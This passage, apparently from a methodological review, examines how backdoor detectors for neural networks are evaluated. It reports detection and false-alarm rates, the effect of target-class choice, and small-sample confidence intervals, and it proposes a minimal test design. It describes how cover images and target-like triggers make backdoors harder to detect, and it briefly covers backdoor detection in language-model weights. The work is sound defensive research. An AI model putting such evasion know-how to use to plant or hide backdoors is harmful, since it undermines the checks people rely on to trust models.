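CSO helped most with backdoors that work on only some source classes, which fits the idea that it makes weak backdoors more visible. It also lowered MMBD's false alarm rate on all three datasets. Neural Cleanse still raised false alarms in 72% of its scans of clean Tiny ImageNet networks, too many for practical use. UNICORN raised false alarms in 48% of its scans of clean CIFAR-10 networks at a 90% threshold. The same threshold had flagged one of 20 clean networks in UNICORN's own paper.

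The averages include some weak results. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned, MMBD's detection rate for the attack that reduces colour levels was 36% with CSO and 0% without it. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 88% and 66%. CSO has less room to improve detection when the backdoor is strong, and it made no real difference for the warping attack at 10% poisoning (96%, compared with 98%).

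Even small numbers of cover images made detection much harder. With a patch for one source class and 0.1% attack images, MMBD with CSO detected 96% of the backdoors when there were no cover images, 70% with 0.1% cover images and 46% with 0.3%. As cover images were added, the share of triggered images from other classes that the model classified as the target class fell from 54% to 12%. Tang and colleagues described this use of cover images in 2019, although Yang and colleagues present the mixture of labels as a new attack.

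CSO should fail if the trigger consists of the target's own features. To test this, Yang and colleagues chose dogs as the target and blended pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. Detection fell only from 100% to 90% as they made the blending stronger. This is hard to explain, because at the strongest setting the triggered images resembled clean dogs (0.64 on a cosine measure) almost as closely as clean dogs resembled each other (0.67). For the trigger that reduces colour levels, where detection was only 36%, the corresponding figures were 0.63 and 0.73. Overlap with the target's features therefore doesn't by itself predict which backdoors CSO will miss.

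### Which target classes researchers test

In the main experiments, the target class was chosen at random for each network, which is better than always using the same one. But the results pool all ten networks, so they don't show whether CSO helped with difficult targets or improved detection slightly for all targets. Ten random draws from ten classes also leave out three or four classes on average, and ten draws from the 43 traffic sign classes leave out at least 33.

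Many experiments do not vary the target at all.

| Experiments | Target class |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (NeuronInspect) | 5 on MNIST, 20 on German traffic signs |
| CEPA tests, 2024 | 9 on CIFAR-10 |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 (repair) | 9 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 0 on four other datasets; also every class at once on CIFAR-10 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 0 on every dataset |
| Yang and colleagues | Random for each network, with pooled results |
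| Chan and Ong | Nine source–target pairs on CIFAR-10, with separate results |

Researchers fix the target class to keep comparisons between attacks fair and to avoid training a set of networks for every class, which takes ten times as long on CIFAR-10 and 43 times as long on traffic signs. Class numbers are arbitrary, but the images in the target class may affect detection. Class 9 on CIFAR-10 is trucks, which have a close neighbour in cars. A backdoor that targets trucks may therefore be harder or easier to detect than one that targets frogs.

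Repeating an experiment with the same target class does not remove the effect of that class on detection. Huang and colleagues' backdoored traffic-sign networks all target sign 20, so if that class happens to have few natural triggers, the detection results are better for all of them.

Chan and Ong's experiments come closest to providing separate evidence for each target, although they examine poisoned training images rather than finished models. They nearly misidentified the target of an attack from cars to dogs, but the dogs stood out more clearly in an attack from cats to dogs. Since both attacks had the same target, the source class or the particular photograph must have made the difference. An experiment that changes source and target together can't separate their effects.

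Attack strength can also vary with the target class. For instance, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attacks worked much better for some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes than for others. A detector tested on ten such networks, one per target class, would seem to miss certain targets because the attacker had barely planted a backdoor there. To compare targets fairly, experimenters must report each class's attack success rate with the detection result, or adjust the share of poisoned images until the success rates match.

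## What a small number of trials can show

An experiment that trains one network per target class cannot separate the effect of the class from random variation between training runs. Comparisons between detectors, trigger types and network designs have the same problem. A few standard calculations show how much one can conclude from ten or twenty networks.

### One trained model is one trial

In a test of whether a detector can identify backdoored models, each trained model is one trial, no matter how many images the experimenter tests it on. With 9,000 triggered images, an experimenter can measure one model's attack success rate to within about a percentage point. But the detector still produces only one result for that model, and its result for the next model may differ.

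When a detector of poisoned images is evaluated on one network, each image is a trial. A test on 5,000 poisoned images precisely estimates the detection rate for the network trained on them. It provides little evidence of how that rate would change with another training run or trigger, because that evidence depends on the number of networks tested.

Scanning a network repeatedly doesn't create new trials either. In the tests of class subspace orthogonalisation, Yang and colleagues scanned each of ten networks five times, which gave 50 results. If $N$ networks are scanned $m$ times each, and the results of two scans of the same network have a correlation of $\rho$, the results are worth about

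$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. That is 50 if the scans of a network are unrelated, 17 if $\rho=0.5$, and 10 if they always agree.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, examine the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may be about the same passage. In their simulations of small tests, even the standard correction for such groups gave unreliable error bars. With ten networks, it is safer to average each network's scans and use the ten averages as the data.

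### Intervals for ten and twenty models

Suppose a detector finds all ten backdoored models in a test. If its true detection rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $p^{10}$. That is 11% for $p=0.8$ and 0.6% for $p=0.6$, so the result is compatible with a true rate of 80% but not 60%.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns this reasoning into a range. A 95% interval excludes a low value of $p$ if a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%, and it excludes high values in the same way. For ten detections in ten, the lower limit solves $p^{10}=0.025$, which gives 69%. For $n$ detections in $n$ models, the limit is

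$$p_{\text{low}}=0.025^{1/n}$$

so twenty in twenty gives 83%. The upper limit for a false alarm rate with no alarms in $n$ clean models is $1-0.025^{1/n}$. Ten clean models without a false alarm therefore allow a true rate of up to 31%.

The more familiar interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when every trial succeeds, because $\hat p$ is then 1, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that it is also too narrow on average. With 100 trials, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

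They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. The choice matters little for ten successes in ten trials, where the Wilson interval's lower limit is 72%. The exact interval is more cautious, which suits a security claim.

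The table gives exact intervals for some of the results in earlier sections.

| Result | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN, warps found | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Neural Cleanse, warps found | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |
| Neural Cleanse, photo filters found | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1–32% |
| UNICORN, clean models flagged | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
| NeuronInspect, patches found | 24 of 24 | 100% | 86–100% |
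| NeuronInspect, clean models flagged | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–84% |
| Expected transferability, clean models flagged | 0 of 145 | 0% | 0–2.5% |

Only the last row supports a claim of a low false alarm rate. Small tests are better at showing that a method fails, as with Neural Cleanse on photo filters, where even the upper limit of the interval is poor. The intervals also assume that future models will resemble the tested ones, so they don't account for changes in network design or training method.

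### Comparing two detectors

If one detector finds nine of ten backdoors and another finds six of a different ten, the gap could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally good detectors would differ at least this much. The five misses can fall among the 20 models in 15,504 ways. In 2,352 of these, or 15%, the first detector has at most one miss. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this, so $p$ is about 0.30.

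For $p$ to fall to 0.03, the first detector would have to find all ten backdoors and the second only five. An experiment needs roughly 40 backdoored models per detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 90% and 60%. UNICORN found 18 of 20 warps and Neural Cleanse found 8, a clearly significant difference, with a $p$ of about 0.002. K-Arm found 20 patches and Neural Cleanse found 19, which is no evidence of a difference.

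A more efficient comparison runs both detectors on the same models and looks only at the models on which they disagree. If the detectors are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose that the better detector finds all six of the other's backdoors and three more. Three disagreements in favour of the same detector give a two-sided $p$ of 0.25, so ten models are still too few. Six disagreements, all in favour of one detector, would give 0.03.

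### The standard error of an AUC

An AUC from ten clean and ten backdoored models compares 100 pairs, which can make it seem more precise than it is. Each model appears in ten of the pairs, so they are not independent trials. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, introduced an approximation for the standard error that allows for this:

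$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_b-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_b\,n_c}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, and $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of backdoored and clean models. $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ approximates the probability that two random backdoored models both score above one random clean model. $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the probability that one random backdoored model scores above two random clean ones.

For $A=0.90$, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. With ten models of each kind, the numerator is $0.09+9\times0.008+9\times0.043=0.55$. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.07. If the 100 pairs were independent, it would be 0.03. With 100 models of each kind, the standard error is 0.02.

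For the small test, two standard errors on either side of 0.90 give a range of about 0.75 to 1.05. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the normal approximation is inaccurate here, but it still shows that an AUC of 0.90 from 20 models could come from either a mediocre detector or an excellent one.

Larger tests also leave some doubt. In the February 2021 TrojAI round, the SRI team's AUC was 0.93 and the Purdue team's was 0.90 on the same 288 models. If half the models were clean, the standard errors are 0.016 and 0.019. If the teams had been tested on separate sets of models, the difference of 0.03 would have a standard error of 0.025. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to reduce this figure when both methods judge the same cases, because cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two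 AUCs, the standard error would be 0.018, and the difference would still be less than two standard errors.

### Chance differences between target classes

Suppose that a detector finds 90% of backdoors whatever the target class, and that an experimenter trains five backdoored models for each of ten classes. The probability of finding three or fewer of the five for a particular class is

$$1-0.9^5-5\times0.9^4\times0.1=0.081$$

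Even if all ten classes are equally easy, the probability that at least one shows a detection rate of 60% or less is $1-(1-0.081)^{10}$, or 57%. About six others will typically show 100%. A reader would probably conclude that the detector has trouble with certain targets.

The same arithmetic applies to testing many classes within one model, where some class is likely to look unusual by chance. Training more models helps slowly, and with 20 models per class there is still a 36% chance that some class will show 75% or less.

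The experimenter should therefore first test whether the classes differ at all. One way is to shuffle the 50 results among the classes thousands of times and record the lowest class rate each time. If shuffling often produces a rate as low as that of the lowest observed class, there is no reason to look for an explanation in that class's images.

Measuring the rate for one class is much more expensive. To estimate a rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points, the number of models has to be about

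$$\frac{1.96^2\times0.9\times0.1}{0.05^2}\approx 140$$

or 1,400 for ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network in the CEPA experiments took 20 minutes to train, so training 1,400 of them would take about 470 hours. Scanning them with CEPA, at two hours each, would take another 2,800. I suspect that this cost, more than a lack of interest, explains why reliable results for each target class are so rare.

### Models that share a training run

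All these calculations assume that the models are independent samples of the models the detector will be used on. Networks trained from different random starting weights come close to meeting this assumption, but networks fine-tuned from one source are more alike. Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuned networks tend to have similar weights, which makes detection easier for methods that compare weights with the source model's. The TrojAI organisers therefore trained from scratch wherever they could.

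Reusing the same clean models in several comparisons also adds less evidence than testing new ones would. UNICORN had one false alarm each for patches, filters and warps, probably on the same 20 clean models each time, so counting these as three false alarms among 60 models would make the interval much too narrow.

Testing clean models that differ only in random seed is not enough to establish a detector's false alarm rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which looks for backdoors in the weights of language models, first measured its false alarm rate on clean models that all had the same training settings. Two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate then scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, but zero false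 alarms in six models is still consistent with a true rate of up to 46%.

UNICORN raised false alarms on one in 20 clean models in its own paper, but on 48% of scans in tests by Yang and colleagues. Even if Yang and colleagues' ten networks count as only ten trials, with about five flagged, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 100 experiments. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks or ran the search are a more plausible cause.

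*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a better way to build a test set, although it concerns networks that locate objects. Its 72 clean models, 18 for each combination of dataset and network design, have random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. The backdoored models vary in trigger pattern, size, position and poisoning rate, and attacks that change an object's class use a random target for each model. If a detector flagged none of the 72 clean models, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be 5%. If it were tested on only the 18 clean models from one combination and flagged none, the limit would be 19%.

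Training also varies from run to run under identical settings. Abad and colleagues tested each of a range of defences ten times, using a patch trigger on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate after the defence fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. With only one run, many of them could have looked either effective or useless.

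### Thresholds chosen on the test data

If the experimenter picks the threshold that works best on the test models, even random scores look informative. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, a detector that assigns random scores will classify about 62% of the models correctly on average at its best threshold, and has a 21% chance of reaching at least 70%. With 100 models of each kind, the average falls to 54%.

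Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their own method and the competing detectors STRIP and TeCO, each at the threshold that gave it the highest defence effectiveness rating. This is fair among the three detectors but less fair to defences that repair the network, which have no threshold to adjust. The tests used many images per network, so chance should add little to the ratings. But a defender has no labelled triggered images with which to find the best threshold, so the published ratings are closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. For practical use, the researchers suggest setting a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted images.

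Choosing between versions of a method after seeing the results causes the same problem. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the best of their three methods for judging images one at a time beat STRIP with a $p$ of 0.026 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. A simple correction for this choice multiplies $p$ by three, to 0.078. The correction is rather strict because the methods are related, but the evidence is still weaker than the original figure suggests. The method that examines many images together had a $p$ of 0.00002, which remains significant after any reasonable correction.

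Separate clean models can supply the threshold, provided there are enough of them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* places it at the highest score of some clean models set aside for this purpose. If there are $k$ such models and the next clean model is of the same kind, each of the $k+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score. The expected false alarm rate is therefore

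$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

This rule needs 19 clean models for an expected false alarm rate of 5%, and 99 for a rate of 1%. For Qwen, one of the language models in the study, the threshold came from a single clean model, which implies an expected rate of 50%. The test produced no false alarms on Qwen, but the rule gives no assurance that this will continue.

### TrojAI's hidden test sets

The TrojAI organisers dealt with threshold selection by keeping the test models secret. As Reese and colleagues describe, they divided each round's models into three sets. Teams received the training set to develop their detectors, then submitted finished software, which the organisers ran without network access on a hidden test set. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their scores, they could gradually fit their detectors to the test set. The organisers used a second hidden set, the holdout,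 to check for this.

The organisers decided against sending out the test models and asking for verdicts, because people might then have inspected difficult models by hand, and the programme's aim was to develop automatic detectors.

The table shows the number of models in each image-classification round. The last column gives the result of Hanley and McNeil's formula for the test set, assuming half its models are clean.

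| Round | Training | Test | Holdout | Standard error of an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.032 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 0.027 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 0.019 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 0.019 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | 0.022 |

Cross-entropy was the main score at first. The early detectors were often right with an alarm threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were badly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and learned to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1 to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The organisers therefore made AUC the main score.

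The change removed one distraction, but also a reason to produce usable probabilities. Reporting both cross-entropy and AUC is better. The programme's evaluators later used both to select good detectors for analysis, by default requiring a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85.

The evaluators also ran the February 2021 submissions on all three sets to look for overfitting. The Purdue team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and it was the first to reach the programme's target. Anyone comparing these versions on the training models alone would have chosen one that did worse on the hidden sets. In the submissions they examined, the evaluators found that test results were not much better than holdout results, so they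 saw no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

A hidden test set doesn't show whether a detector will work on models made in another way, so the evaluators took the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. The Purdue team's August detectors did well on August models, but their success carried over only slightly to December models and hardly at all to February models. Its February detectors transferred better, and some had good results on August models and fair results on December models. The SRI team's February detectors did well in their own round but did not transfer well to the earlier ones.

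Even 288 models cover very little of what an attacker could do. Reese and colleagues estimate that the properties varied in the February 2021 round, such as trigger type and network design, allow about 900 million combinations, but the evaluators analysed about 300 models. A test of this size can measure average performance well, but it includes few models with any particular combination.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) applies the same separation on a smaller scale, with 180 models for developing the detector and another 50 for testing it, half of each set clean. One experiment drew 500 random groups of 28 development models and averaged the results, which shows how much the detector depends on its examples. All 500 repetitions used the same 50 test models, so they don't make the test set larger.

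### What published tests usually cover

Most research groups cannot train thousands of networks, and the review by Abad and colleagues shows where they scale back their experiments. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, mostly from nine leading conferences, and includes both detectors and methods that repair networks.

- Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. (The review's introduction gives the 73% as the share tested on these two datasets, while its conclusion gives it as the share tested only on them, which is a much stronger claim.)
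- Papers typically used three datasets, one to three kinds of network and between one and five attacks. The most common attacks were the patch from *BadNets* and the blended trigger, both from 2017.
- About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it.
- Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model. More of them have done so in recent years, though often vaguely.

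The lack of tests on clean models is the most serious gap for a detector. Without them, the false alarm rate can't be measured, and a program that flags every model would get a perfect detection rate. The narrow choice of datasets is easier to defend, because small networks allow more trials for the same money. But several papers in this field used small datasets and still trained only one or two networks per attack.

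Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful patch attacks across different networks but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. With so few models, the small differences in results between network designs may be due to chance.

### A minimal test design

A useful test of one detector on one network design and one type of trigger needs about 300 models.

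| Purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | 100 clean |
| Measuring the false alarm rate | 100 other clean |
| Measuring the detection rate | 100 backdoored, ten for each of ten target classes |

The test could run as follows.

1. Train every model from its own random starting weights, and vary the learning rate and batch size among both clean and backdoored models. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the training settings.
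2. Measure each backdoored model's attack success rate. Before any scan, replace those below a fixed minimum, such as 90%.
3. Scan the first 100 clean models and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. A new clean model then has about a 5% chance of exceeding it. With a different 100 models, the true rate could easily be 2% or 10%, which is why the second clean set is necessary.
4. Fix every other setting and scan the remaining 200 models once. Give the counts along with the percentages. If the detector finds 90 of 100 backdoors and flags 5 of 100 clean models, the intervals are 82–95% and 2–11%.
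5. If the detector finds six or fewer of the ten backdoors for some target class, train 30 new models for that class. When all classes have a true rate of 90%, there is a 12% chance that at least one will need this check.

The new models matter because the experimenter picked the class for its low result in the first ten, which makes those ten biased evidence. If the class's true detection rate is 90%, the chance of finding 21 or fewer of the 30 new backdoors is 1 in 500.

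Each additional type of trigger needs another 100 backdoored models but can reuse the clean ones. A different network design needs new clean models too, since its scores may have a different range. To compare two detectors, the experimenter should run both on all the models and count the models on which they disagree.

At 20 minutes per model, training 300 networks takes 100 hours. Reese and colleagues report training times of 5 to 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each of their image classifiers, so 300 of those would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. A group that can train only ten models of each kind can still use them to reject a poor detector without running the full test. If the detector finds only two of ten backdoors, the upper limit on its true detection rate is 56%.
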